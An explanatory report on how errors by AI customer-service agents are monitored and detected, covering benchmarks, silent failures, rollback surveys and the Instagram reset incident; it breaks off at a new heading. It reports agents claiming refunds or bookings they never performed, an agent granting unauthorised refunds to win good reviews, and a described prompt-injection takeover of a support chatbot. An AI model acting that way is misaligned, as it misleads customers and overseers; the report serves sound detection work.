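# Detecting errors by AI customer-service agents: monitoring, logs and audit trails in live contact centres

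## What does an AI customer-service agent decide, and what counts as an error?

An AI customer-service agent is a language-model system that converses with customers and can use software tools to act for them, for example by looking up an order, refunding a payment, rebooking a flight or resetting a password. Each request it makes to another system is a tool call. When the agent cannot or should not finish the job, it can transfer the conversation to a human, which contact centres call a handoff. One agent can serve thousands of people a day, so it can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anybody checks. Monitoring means comparing what the agent did with what it should have done, early enough for the result to be useful.

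In an AI agent, the language model picks each step as it goes, whereas in a workflow a developer fixes the order of the steps in advance. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, which describes the agents that the digital bank Nubank runs for its customers. Nubank's agents follow a pattern called ReAct, short for "reason and act", in which the model reasons in text, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it has finished, failed or can do nothing more without the customer. Customer-service agents often have only five to fifteen tools, but the cases they handle vary widely.

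### One conversation, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a retailer's agent handles 10,000 conversations a day. The retailer allows refunds within 30 days of purchase, but a badly edited help page leads the agent to grant them for up to 60 days. The mistake affects 50 conversations a day, at an average cost of $80 each. The customers are pleased, so none complain.

One of the 50 customers bought a coat 45 days ago and wants a refund. The agent makes a decision at every step of handling her request.

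1. It reads her message, together with its standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the conversation so far, and decides what she wants. That is easy here. It is harder with a request like "I need to change my trip", an example from *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a study of a large conversational assistant. There the vague wording could trigger the wrong policy when the assistant should have asked a question.
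2. It searches the company's help pages and decides which passage governs the case. It settles on the badly edited page.
3. It chooses a tool call and fills in the details: an order lookup, for this customer, with this order number. Making no call is a decision too, for instance when the agent skips an identity check.
4. It reads the result and decides what the result means. The coat is 45 days old, 45 is less than 60, so the coat qualifies. Plenty can go wrong at this point even with good policy text. The error categories in *FAMA* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, include miscounted items, wrong prices or dates, and data that the agent attributes to the wrong person or object. The agent then goes back to step 3 and calls the refund tool for $80.
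5. It decides what to tell her: that the money is on its way, and perhaps that the shop takes returns for 60 days.
6. It closes the conversation or hands it off. Nubank's design falls back on human staff when confidence is low. Nothing about the coat looks doubtful, and the agent closes.

The agent found a page, applied it faithfully and got the arithmetic right, so no component malfunctioned. The refund is still an error, because decisions are judged against the policy the company means to apply, not the text the agent retrieved. At 50 such conversations a day, the retailer pays out $4,000 that it does not owe, through a fault in one conversation out of 200. According to Digital Today, the IBM executive Suja Viswesan has described a similar real case, in which a customer-service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own.

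### Five kinds of error

AI agents can fail customers and companies in five ways that matter for monitoring, because each leaves evidence in a different place. The transcript is the text the customer and agent exchanged. The other systems are the order, payment, mail and customer-record systems the agent acts on.

| Kind of error | Example at the retailer | Mark in the transcript | Mark in another system |
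|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | The agent tells a customer that returns stay open for 60 days | The sentence itself | None, though the true policy sits elsewhere |
| Wrong action | The agent refunds the 45-day-old coat | At most an announcement | The refund |
| Claim of an action never performed | "I've refunded you", with no refund call | The claim | A gap where the refund should be |
| Failure to hand off | The agent keeps answering a customer who reports a hijacked account | The customer's plea and the unhelpful reply | Usually none |
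| Disclosure of someone else's data | An order notice goes to a stranger | Often none | The recipient's address, set against the owner of the order |

One conversation can contain several of these errors. The coat refund is a wrong action, and the agent also makes a false statement when it explains the 60 days.

A reader of the transcript alone would not catch an agent's false claim to have taken an action or completed a task, because it reads exactly like a true one. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that reported sending messages, uploading files and completing bookings without making the matching tool calls. In a travel-booking test, the agent announced payment and reservation confirmations that no tool had returned, then took further real steps based on them. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with business software,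 distinguishes between claiming an action that appears nowhere in the trace (the ordered record of everything the agent received, produced and did) and claiming success when the evidence shows that the task was not complete.

Disclosure errors can be even harder to see. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) has two cases in which an agent sends the same order notification through the same final action. They differ only in the contact record, which points to the verified customer in one case and to somebody else in the other, making the second notification a leak. In a survey by the vendor Sinch, reported in CXM's *Most Enterprises Have Had to Pull a Live AI Agent Offline*, exposure of personal data was the most commonly named cause of rolling back an agent, cited by 31% of the organisations that had done so.

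A reviewer can spot a missed handoff in the transcript, but only if they know when the agent should have passed the conversation to a human. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* notes that safety-sensitive problems with check-in or access can need a human even when a help article covers the subject. In those cases, an agent that finds the article and quotes it correctly has still made an error if it doesn't hand off the conversation.

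Skipped steps fit none of the five neatly. If the agent skips verifying a caller's identity, no harm follows when the caller is genuine, but the omission leads to a disclosure when the caller is an impostor. It seems best to treat such lapses as departures from the workflow, a wider class that causes many of the errors. In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) found four common departures among 35 agents on the platform of their employer, Yellow.ai: skipped tool calls, broken rules, steps in the wrong order, and jumps straight to the last step. They also warn that a wrong tool name in an agent's instructions makes the tool call fail without showing the user an error.

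### How often agents depart from the workflow

Dialpad, a business-communications company, has produced the most detailed measurement for ordinary customer support. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) starts from about 350,000 transcripts of real conversations in ten industries. A language model extracted the steps human staff took, and the researchers grouped similar sequences into 858 workflows. Automated filtering and then expert review cut these to 80 "skills", each a set of written instructions with its own tools and guardrails. For example, the skill for rescheduling an installation visit requires the agent to verify the caller's identity before revealing the appointment, confirm the existing date before changing it, and never promise an exact arrival time.

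The researchers built 500 test scenarios from the skills and ran 17 models through them. Another model played the customer, and simulated tools responded to the tool calls. Five language models acting as judges then scored every transcript against written criteria. To pass, a model had to end the conversation properly (by completing the task, or with a justified handoff or refusal), score at least 4 out of 5 for following the workflow and for respecting the guardrails, and never claim to have taken an action it hadn't.

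All five judges ranked GPT-5.4 first. It passed 45.0% of the scenarios on average, but its pass rate is uncertain because the results ranged from 33.8% with the strictest judge to 58.6% with the most lenient. Gemini-2.5-Flash came third, with an average of 35.9%. The best open-weight model under 20 billion parameters, the size companies choose to save money and time, passed 21.6%.

Pass rates were much higher on a mechanical check of whether the agent had called the required tools, recovered from any call to a tool it did not have, and ended the conversation. GPT-5.4 passed this check in 90.6% of scenarios. Because an overall pass also required passing the check, about half of the GPT-5.4 conversations that passed it still failed with the judges. Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, passed the check in 86.8% of scenarios and passed overall in 10.8%.

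A live deployment should do better than this, probably by a good deal. The models had only the instructions to work from, with no tuning for the task and reasoning set to a minimum, and the test left out the newest frontier models. The customers and tools were simulated. Impossible tasks don't explain the failures, since the researchers kept only scenarios that GPT-5.5 had been able to complete. The grading was generous in one respect, because the judges were told not to mark an agent down on workflow or tool use for missing a fact that never appeared in its context. The retailer's agent, which followed a bad help page, would lose no points on workflow or tool use for its 60-day refunds.

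The gap between reaching the right outcome and following the required process is wider in regulated services. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 120 simulated tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and three other fields. In one task, a customer disputes a bank transaction. An agent can file the dispute without giving the customer a notice that US rules require, and the bank's records will look the same as if it had given the notice. Of 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right outcome, and 13.8% did so while following the required process. In banking, the figures were 94.3% and 5.7%. The grading was strict, since missing one requirement, however minor, failed the run. The automated grader agreed with a human expert on only 88% of the conversations used to develop it. Many of these failures would not have harmed the customer, but a regulator might object to them,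 and a check of the final record would not detect them.

Vendors report much better numbers for agents in service. Chaitanya and Gundakaram put the "production reliability" of their 35 agents at 99% over three weeks. That figure is the share of daily test runs without a single failure. The tests used simulated conversations largely written by their own system, which had already repaired the agents to pass them. The result shows that tuning helps a great deal on known cases. Neither this figure nor the benchmarks measure errors with real customers, so the error rate of a well-maintained live agent remains poorly known.

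Another vendor, ChatSee.ai, counted more than 10,000 failure events for its report *The State of Enterprise AI Failures: 2026*. Ellison, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that breakdowns in execution and escalation dominate, ahead of the invented facts that have received most of the public attention. The count is a vendor's tally from mixed sources, but it can show that these failures occur in practice and that a company needs to check more than whether its agent's statements are true. It cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many conversations went right. The ranking is also uncertain, because a failure is counted only after somebody notices it, and a customer whose agent won't transfer them to a person is far more likely to complain than one who receives $80 they weren't owed.

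### How contact centres check human staff

Contact centres had to find mistakes long before they had AI agents. They record calls, and a reviewer listens to a sample and scores each call on a checklist. Complaints and satisfaction surveys are meant to reveal the mistakes that this review misses.

A manual of the US tax agency, the IRS (2009), describes a system that records both an employee's voice and screen activity, so a reviewer can compare what the caller heard with what the employee did. The agency normally erased these recordings within 45 days, and it drew a separate sample for quality review. In three months of 2025, the agency recorded nearly 3.8 million calls on two groups of telephone lines. Its auditor, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2026), listened to 200 of them and found that the service fell short in 52, or 26%. From this it estimated that about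 a million callers had received poor service. A sample of 200 is large enough to detect a fault that affects one call in four, but it would include only about one case of the retailer's refund fault.

Scorecards also contain errors. In *Improved Internal Controls and Contact Recording Are Needed*, an audit of the IRS's walk-in centres, 2,500 of 11,839 scorecards (21%) had mistakes that affected the accuracy rating. Of 310 scorecards, 306 had mistakes in some other measure, such as procedure or timeliness.

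Operators of AI agents have adopted the surveys and also measure automation. A satisfaction score averages the ratings that customers give after a conversation. The transactional net promoter score is based on how likely customers say, right after the contact, that they are to recommend the company. The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without a handoff, whether or not the customer's problem was solved. Nubank tracks a similar measure, the self-service rate. Gupta and colleagues point out that this rate usually trades off against satisfaction, because a company can raise its ratings by sending hard cases and angry customers straight to humans. In Nubank's card-delivery service, however, both improved, the promoter score by 37 points and self-service by 29.

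Neither number measures whether the agent applied the right policy. The customer with the 45-day-old coat got a quick, polite answer and her money back, so she is likely to rate the conversation highly. The conversation also counts as contained, because no human had to step in.

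## How does an error happening differ from an error being noticed?

At the retailer, weeks can pass between the agent's first 60-day refund and the moment somebody realises that refunds are going wrong. Five points in time matter for monitoring an error. The days in the table are invented.

| Point | Meaning | At the retailer | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | The agent makes the error for the first time | It refunds a coat bought 45 days earlier | 0 |
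| First available signal | Evidence exists from which somebody could spot the error | The order system holds both the purchase date and the refund date | 0 |
| Recognition | Someone able to act understands that the agent is making an error | An accountant compares the dates and tells the manager in charge of the agent | 43 |
| Containment | The agent stops making the error | An engineer switches off the refund tool | 44 |
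| Repair | The company removes the cause and deals with past cases | The web team corrects the help page, and managers decide what to do about refunds already paid | 47 |

Containment in this sense means stopping the harm. It has nothing to do with the containment rate.

The detection delay is the time from an error's first occurrence to its recognition, which for the retailer was 43 days. The evidence was available from the first refund, and the whole delay arose because nobody compared two dates. A faster alarm would have helped only if somebody had thought to set one for refunds after day 30.

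An error counts as recognised only when someone who can act on it knows about it. Suppose an AI agent tells a customer "I've refunded you" without calling the refund tool. A week later the customer phones to ask where the money is, and an employee issues the refund manually. Both people now know that something went wrong, but neither can change the AI agent, and the employee may take the error for a one-off. The detection delay keeps growing until somebody who can see the pattern and stop it learns of the problem.

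### What a day of delay costs

For an error that repeats at a steady rate, a rough estimate of the harm is:

harm ≈ errors per day × cost per error × days until containment

At 50 wrong refunds a day and $80 each, the retailer loses $4,000 if it contains the fault after one day, $28,000 after seven days, and $176,000 (2,200 refunds) after 44 days.

With the formula, a company can compare the savings from better accuracy and faster detection. Halving the error rate would save the retailer $88,000 over the 44 days. Stopping the fault on day 7, with the error rate unchanged, would save $148,000. A company that spends its whole budget on accuracy and none on detection may be choosing the more expensive of the two improvements.

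The estimate is cruder for other errors. The rate may climb, for example if customers tell each other that the shop now takes coats back after two months. Some harm also occurs after the error is contained. If the agent promised a customer a 60-day return on day 43, the customer may bring the coat back weeks after the engineer has switched off the tool. When a single error is very harmful, as when the agent hands an account to an impostor, fast detection protects later customers but does little for the first, because most of the damage is done at the first occurrence.

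### Why the dashboard stays normal

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the systems that run language models, divides them into loud and silent. A loud failure triggers standard monitoring because a server crashes, a request times out or an error code appears. In a silent failure, the system returns a success code and passes every health check but gets the task wrong. Engineers fix loud failures because alarms alert them to the problem. According to *FailureAtlas*, silent failures are therefore under-represented in bug reports and reliability figures, though by their nature nobody can say by how much.

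The refund fault is silent in this sense. A typical dashboard would show the following while it lasts:

| Indicator | What it measures | During the refund fault |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | Whether the agent is available | Normal |
| Response time | How quickly it answers | Normal |
| Tool success rate | Whether tool calls complete | Normal, since the refunds go through |
| Containment rate | Whether conversations end without a handoff | Normal or slightly better |
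| Satisfaction score | How customers who answer the survey rate the conversation | Normal or slightly better |

Technical indicators can stay normal even when an error has a technical cause. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system whose customer-profile service began to time out occasionally. The system filled the gaps with stored or default values, which had the right format but lacked important fields. The next stage treated the profiles as complete and approved some requests that it should have refused. The logs showed no failures. Companies usually track slow responses from such a service separately from shifts in decisions, and the pattern became visible only when the two were compared.

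In another of Pandey's cases, the first step of a process mistook a client for a near-duplicate in the records. The second step fetched the wrong client's profile, and the third applied the risk rules to it correctly. Each step passed its own checks, and the fault took several days to find. Pandey reports longer delays, from one week to several, for systems that recommend or rank content. The paper illustrates how such faults stay hidden, but it names no companies, gives no count of cases and takes most of its examples from outside customer service, so it can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

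Business indicators have a different weakness, which comes from how they are defined. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, a conversation can count as resolved if the customer stops replying and the agent is not waiting for an answer, according to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness*. A conversation will therefore count as resolved if the customer believes a wrong answer and leaves, and it may also count if the customer reads the wrong answer and gives up. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* similarly defines a "soft" resolution as one where the customer leaves without asking for more help.

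Redefining a metric can also change its value even if the agent performs the same. Until May 2026, the customer-service software company Zendesk counted only "verified" conversations in its automated resolution rate, meaning those with additional signs that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the rate now also includes "contained" conversations, which the agent handled without human involvement or follow-up. If 450 of 1,000 conversations are verified and 250 are contained, the old formula gives 45% and the new one gives 70%. Zendesk warned its clients that the rate might rise. It shows the two groups separately and charges only for verified conversations, but a manager who looks only at the headline rate could still mistake the increase for an improvement in the agent.

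People may explicitly confirm a solution and discover later that it was wrong, as an Intercom customer points out in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a post on the company's user forum. The customer asks for a count of people who open a new conversation within a set time. That count would help detect errors that annoy people, but the woman with the coat has no reason to come back.

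Satisfaction scores can also hide errors that affect few customers, because they are averages, and Microsoft's includes only customers who answered the survey. Suppose the retailer's agent had the opposite fault and refused 50 valid refunds a day. If one customer in ten answers the survey, the retailer gets 1,000 ratings a day, five of them from customers it wrongly refused. If all five give one star instead of five, the average falls by 0.02 points. Scores can reward the wrong behaviour too. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, summarising a CNBC article, mentions a customer-service AI that granted unauthorised refunds to win positive reviews, probably the same case that Viswesan described.

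Some products now rate the agent's answers. Copilot Studio has an AI check a sample for completeness, relevance and groundedness, meaning how well the source supports the answer. The 60-day answer would probably pass, because it is complete, relevant and supported by the badly edited help page.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

Few people have recorded how long such failures last. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) did so over eight weeks for one system, a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising notes and research papers, and sent the results to its owner through messaging apps. The system had many safeguards for its size, with 4,286 unit tests, which each check a small piece of code, and 827 governance checks, which compare the system with written rules for its setup and behaviour.

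Wu included an incident if it reached the live system, went through a period when all automated indicators were normal, and ended with a full written analysis. Twenty-two incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 met these criteria, and the period of normal indicators lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

The 13-hour incident began when the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in a file it was using as a scratchpad. The agent had chosen the file's name, which happened to be reserved. Text in that file instructed the system to answer with a fixed code whenever nothing needed attention, and another component removed the code from outgoing messages. Every reply to the owner was therefore blank, although each component worked as designed.

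At the other extreme, backups to an external disk failed because the operating system denied them access. The diagnostic tools were denied access too and returned empty results, which made it look as if nothing was wrong. Wu counts all 60 days as time when the failure went undetected, but elsewhere calls them an investigation, during which six explanations failed over several weeks. Part of that time was evidently spent diagnosing a known problem, so the failure must have been noticed in less than 60 days. Across all the incidents, Wu estimates that finding a silent failure took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it.

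The long-lived failures sat in places that no test reached, such as the gap between the list of jobs that should run and the jobs that did run. Complicated code was not what made them last. For months, 67 of the checks executed no code and reported a pass every time. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking a rule to test a new check, which failed to detect the violation.

A person reading the assistant's output eventually caught about 70% of the failures. For example, the owner noticed that a digest looked shallow, or that yesterday's analysis had never arrived. Wu then set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would, without doing any programming, and kept finding more problems this way than the automated checks did.

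Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the governance checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them and given a partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks Wu added afterwards would block 13 of the 15 (87%) from recurring, counting partial protection. Software engineers call a check written for a past fault a regression test. It can work very well against that fault without giving any protection against the next new one.

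The 0% shows that a company can have hundreds of passing checks and still have serious faults that none of them covers. It doesn't show that the checks were useless, because any problem they caught in time would never have become a silent incident and so would not be among the 15. The 87% is a judgement about what the new checks would stop, made by the people who wrote them.

The study has other limits, most of which Wu acknowledges. It covers a single personal assistant with one human operator. The operator classified the incidents with an AI model, Claude, and no independent coders checked the classification. Claude also drafted the paper, though the incident records are public. The study doesn't include failures that were still silent when it ended, so the longest delays may be longer than 60 days.

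The 70% is the figure least likely to apply to a contact centre. Wu's operator read the output, knew what it should have contained, and could repair the system. In a contact centre, these abilities are split among different people. Customers read every reply, but they often don't know the policy, and some of them gain from the mistake. The managers who know the policy read few replies. The study supports having knowledgeable people read real conversations, but a contact centre cannot rely on its customers to do this.

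### When an error turns into a believable message

In four of Wu's 22 incidents, the model turned an internal error into a fluent, credible but false message. Wu calls these incidents "fail-plausible", and ordinary software rarely produces them. In the clearest case, the error became a false message in five steps.

1. A malformed character in some text from the web cut short a request to a language model.
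2. The request failed with an error message.
3. A logging function wrote that message to the same channel that carried the results, so the system stored it as if it were a finding.
4. A second model, whose job was to look for themes across the stored findings, saw a collection of error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)
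5. The system sent this to the owner as part of a routine digest.

There was no such crisis. The model produced a story from its input, as it was built to do, but the input was rubbish. The most important fix changed one line of code to send error messages to a separate channel.

In another case, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as though the assistant had said it. Thirty-six minutes later, the owner asked an unrelated question. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert, and told the owner to change a security setting on the computer. In a third case, the model failed to write a weekly review, and a simple backup program sent out leftover headings instead. The status file recorded that the model had done the work, and for weeks the result looked acceptable at a casual glance.

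The same thing could happen in customer service. An agent looks up a parcel, and the tool returns "warehouse service unavailable", meaning that a computer is down. The agent tells the customer that the warehouse has closed temporarily and the parcel will be late. The customer thanks it and leaves. An ordinary program would have shown an error page, which the customer might have reported, but the agent's answer hides the error and gives the customer a reason not to complain.

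As when an agent announces a refund but never makes it, the first available signal is outside the transcript. In this case it is in the tool's reply. Wu's operator could recognise some made-up claims without such a record. For example, one digest announced a new release of the operator's own project, and the operator knew there hadn't been one. Customers seldom know that much about the company they are dealing with.

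### What rollback rates reveal

A rollback, in which a company withdraws a deployed agent or returns it to an earlier version, is one visible result of noticing an error. In May 2026, Sinch (2026), which sells communications infrastructure, published a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. In the survey, 74% reported having rolled back or shut down a customer-communications agent because of a "governance failure", which covers data leaks, invented statements and agents that could not be audited. The figure was 81% among organisations that described their guardrails as fully mature.

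The 74% rollback figure applies to organisations that had put an agent into service. If those are the 62% of respondents whose agents were already live, about 46% of all organisations surveyed had been through a rollback. That is still a lot, but it is less than the 74% that the press release attributes to "enterprises" in general.

One of the causes bears directly on monitoring. In Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), the text says that 16% of rollbacks cannot be fully diagnosed because there is no audit trail. The answers to the survey question point to a different figure. Respondents chose one of six options, and two versions of the page give slightly different results:

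| Answer | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, because of invented statements or brand risk | 20.8% | 22% |
| Yes, because of a leak of personal data | 30.7% | 31% |
| Yes, because of a lack of auditability | 16.8% | 16% |
| Yes, for another governance reason | 5.9% | 4% |
| No | 22.8% | 24% |
| Don't know | 3% | 2% |

Each column adds up to about 100% with the "No" answers included, so the 16% is a share of everyone who answered the question. Among those who reported a rollback, it comes to about 22%, and the figure for leaks of personal data rises from 31% to about 42%. The regional editions of the survey support this reading. In the North American edition of Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox*, the three named causes account for 23%, 23% and 13% of organisations, which together come close to the region's overall rollback rate of 63%. The edition for Europe, the Middle East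 and Africa (2026) describes its own 16% as a share of leaders. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* repeats the survey's original wording and lists the 16% among the leading factors behind rollbacks.

The answer "lack of auditability" is also ambiguous. Sinch takes it to mean that the company could not find out what had gone wrong. But if a company's lawyers or auditors found that an agent did not keep adequate records, the company might withdraw it even though it had done nothing wrong.

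### Do mature companies see failures sooner?

Companies with the best guardrails roll back more agents. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which means they see failures that other companies miss. Daniel Morris, its chief product officer, said that the most advanced organisations "aren't failing less; they're seeing failures sooner."

A company whose agent has fewer faults can be more likely to report a rollback because it monitors the agent better. In a hypothetical example, two companies roll back their agents whenever they notice a fault. Company A's agent has two faults, and the company has an independent 50% chance of noticing each. It will miss both 25% of the time, so its chance of a rollback is 75%. Company B's agent has one fault, which the company has an 80% chance of noticing, so its chance of a rollback is 80%.

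Company C has three faults and the same 50% chance of noticing each. Its chance of a rollback is 87.5%, the highest of all, even though it is worse than Company A. A high rollback rate can therefore reflect either good detection or many faults, and companies with mature guardrails probably have more opportunities for faults.

They may run more agents. Sinch's blog article *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that the average deployment covers 3.3 channels, such as web chat, email and phone. Sinch's *Infrastructure is where the race gets decided* (2026) reports that the retailers with the most mature guardrails also have the highest deployment rates. Sinch's *Investing in trust isn’t enough* (2026) attributes the growing work on guardrails to "more agents, more channels, more compliance requirements".

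They may also have used agents for longer. The survey asked whether a company had *ever* rolled one back, so a company's answer can change from no to yes but not back. If every company had a 10% chance of its first rollback each month, 75% would have had one after 13 months and 81% after 16, a gap about as large as the one between Sinch's two figures. For the same reason, Sinch's finding that the rate "doesn't decline with experience" means little.

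The causation could also run the other way, since a company that has had to withdraw an agent has a strong motive to build better guardrails. It would then report both a rollback and mature guardrails in the survey, although the guardrails had not helped to find the fault.

Survey answers also varied by job role. Sinch's *The visibility gap that’s dividing leaders* (2026) reports that 78% of technical leaders said their organisation had rolled back an agent, against 69% of business leaders. In healthcare, 36% of top executives called their guardrails fully mature, but only 18% of directors and managers did. These differences are as large as the one Sinch wants to explain. They lend some support to its general point, since people further from the technology seem to hear about fewer failures, but they also make "fully mature" a doubtful measure of how good a company's monitoring is.

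Sinch has a commercial interest in the result. It argues that communications platforms such as its own should provide many of the safety controls that companies now build themselves. Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) says that the company commissioned and sponsored the survey, while an independent panel supplied the respondents. In the same press release, Morris used the 81% as evidence that governance is not the fix, because otherwise mature teams would roll back less, and also as evidence that mature teams have better monitoring and control. If the second interpretation is right, the figure is not evidence against governance.

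The regional results are of little help. North America had the lowest rollback rate (63%) and the largest share of engineering teams that spend at least half their time on guardrails (87%). If more work on guardrails generally exposed more failures, one would expect a higher rollback rate there, but time spent building guardrails is a poor measure of monitoring.

Better monitoring probably explains part of the gap, because a company cannot roll back an agent over a fault it never finds. We don't know how large that part is. The word "sooner" goes beyond the evidence, because the rollback question covered only whether a company had withdrawn an agent, not how long the fault had lasted. A proper test would record when each fault began and when somebody recognised it, and compare companies with similar numbers of agents and months in service.

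## How were errors found in real deployments, and how long did it take?

Few companies publish when an agent's error began or when they recognised it. Meta, which owns Instagram, disclosed both dates in June 2026 because the state of Maine asks for them on its data breach form. In its entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta dated the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, and reported that 20,225 people were affected. The detection delay was therefore 44 days, with an average of about 460 people affected per day.

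### Password resets at Meta

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a fault in an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Users could ask the tool to email them a password-reset link, but it failed to check that the email address was on file for the account. As a result, it sent links to people who did not own the accounts. They could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent by text message.

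Evidence of the error existed from the first wrong reset, because the system had both the address on file and the address it sent the link to. Meta counted the affected accounts in each state within five days of learning what to look for. A daily count of reset links sent to addresses not on file should have been zero, but it was probably in the hundreds during those six weeks.

The April start date in the filing is uncertain. Isaac and Tan (2026) write in the New York Times article *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* that hackers discovered the bug in May, which cannot be right if the breach began in April. A photo caption in the same article puts the discovery in March, the month Meta launched the support chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions*, the news site 404 Media also reported that the method had circulated since March in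 groups on the messaging app Telegram. If so, the delay was two to three months. The filing may give the date of the first takeover Meta could identify.

The number of victims is also uncertain. According to internal documents seen by Isaac and Tan, about 34,000 accounts were affected, of which 20,000 were breached. Meta's count excludes accounts protected by two-factor authentication, which could explain much of the difference. Meta also calls its figure an upper bound, because the rightful owners may have made some of the logins.

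It is also not known how the takeovers were spread over the 44 days. If they happened at a steady 460 a day, discovery after a week would have limited the number to about 3,200. But many more hackers may have learned the method towards the end. In that case, most of the harm came late, and even an alarm in the sixth week would have prevented much of it.

### Who noticed the resets?

Meta's letter gives a Sunday as the date it discovered the fault, but does not explain how. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that word of the weakness began to spread through several Telegram channels that day, and that intruders defaced well-known accounts over the same weekend. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* describes a wave of complaints on X and Reddit. The first press report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, appeared on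 Monday and mentions that groups of hackers and security researchers had been sharing recordings for several days.

Outsiders therefore seem to have noticed first. An internal alarm could have gone off on the same Sunday by coincidence, but Meta would have had good reason to mention it. The most famous hijacked account, the dormant Instagram account of the Obama White House, may not belong to this incident. Someone used it to post political messages, and most reports treat this as the same attack. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, Meta confirmed that hack but disputed that it involved the support tool.

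The intruders changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about 80 a day. Owners would hardly miss such a change, so the victims had plenty of reason to complain earlier. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, wrote on X that she had received several reset requests and that somebody had changed her password without her knowledge.

But a victim could see only that the account was gone, not that Meta's own support system had helped the thief. Thieves have stolen short, valuable usernames for years by tricking the owners or bribing staff at phone companies, so one more theft was not a sign of a new fault. Somebody had to compare many cases to find that they all involved the same tool. Victims also told 404 Media that they had no way to escalate the problem to a human.

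Meta's measure of success may also have hidden the fault. The company told the New York Times that, because of its AI agents, 30% more people in the United States and Canada recovered hacked accounts in 2025. The article does not explain how Meta counts a recovery. If the count includes everyone who completes a reset and logs in, each takeover in the spring of 2026 would have counted as a successful recovery.

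### Was the chatbot at fault?

Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told the New York Times that some internal checks had failed but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

Most press accounts blame the chatbot. The Next Web reports that the chatbot complied without verifying who was asking, and adds that a human employee would have checked. Security experts told Reuters that the attack was a prompt injection, in which someone words a message so that the model disregards its instructions.

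The press reports and Meta's explanation conflict less than they seem to. The reports rest largely on the hackers' own recordings, which show what the chatbot did but not what the software behind it was supposed to check. If the system will send a link to any address, hackers can take over accounts without prompt injection, so Meta's explanation is enough to account for the takeovers. But the explanation comes from Meta itself, which had a product to protect. In early June it introduced a "business agent" that other companies can use to serve their customers.

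The claim that the tool worked properly is true only if "the tool" excludes the check it depended on. Sending a reset link to a stranger is a wrong action by the standard applied to the coat refund, whichever component allowed it. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift blamed the design, telling Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

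The disagreement affects where reviewers would find evidence. If hackers manipulated the chatbot, the transcripts would contain the manipulation, and an attentive reader might have spotted it. If Meta is right, many of the transcripts would look like ordinary requests for help with a lost account. A reviewer would have had to compare the address in the conversation with the one on file, the same check that would have blocked the resets.

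### What did Meta switch off?

Meta wrote that on the day of discovery it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code from service and cancelled all of the tool's outstanding reset links. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, took this to mean that Meta had disabled the chatbot. The internal documents seen by Isaac and Tan describe a narrower step, in which staff agreed "to leave all products on" and to pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password.

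Both descriptions can be true if the experiment was the only route to the faulty code. In that case, Meta closed one way of reaching its AI support and left the others available. This can be sensible when a company knows exactly where a fault is, but it is riskier while the company is still looking. Meta's letter also announced a review of similar recovery processes across its platforms, so it had not yet ruled out related faults.

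Stone said on Monday 1 June that the issue "has already been fixed". But in the letter, dated that Friday, the company said it would fix the issue before relaunching the tool. It had apparently contained the error but not yet fixed the cause.

Some reports cast doubt even on the containment. On Tuesday, more users said they had lost their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to TechCrunch reporting cited by The Next Web. This evidence is weak. An owner who reported a loss on Tuesday could have lost the account on Sunday. Meta was also forcing the owners of affected accounts to prove their identity before logging in, which some may have mistaken for a hack. And people who sell stolen usernames benefit if buyers believe more are coming. But Meta's letter gives no date for the last takeover, so only the company's own statement supports the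 claim that the harm stopped on 31 May.

Victims began receiving security warnings in early June. The Maine filing lists 19 June as the date of formal notification, 63 days after the breach began.

### The policy that Cursor never had

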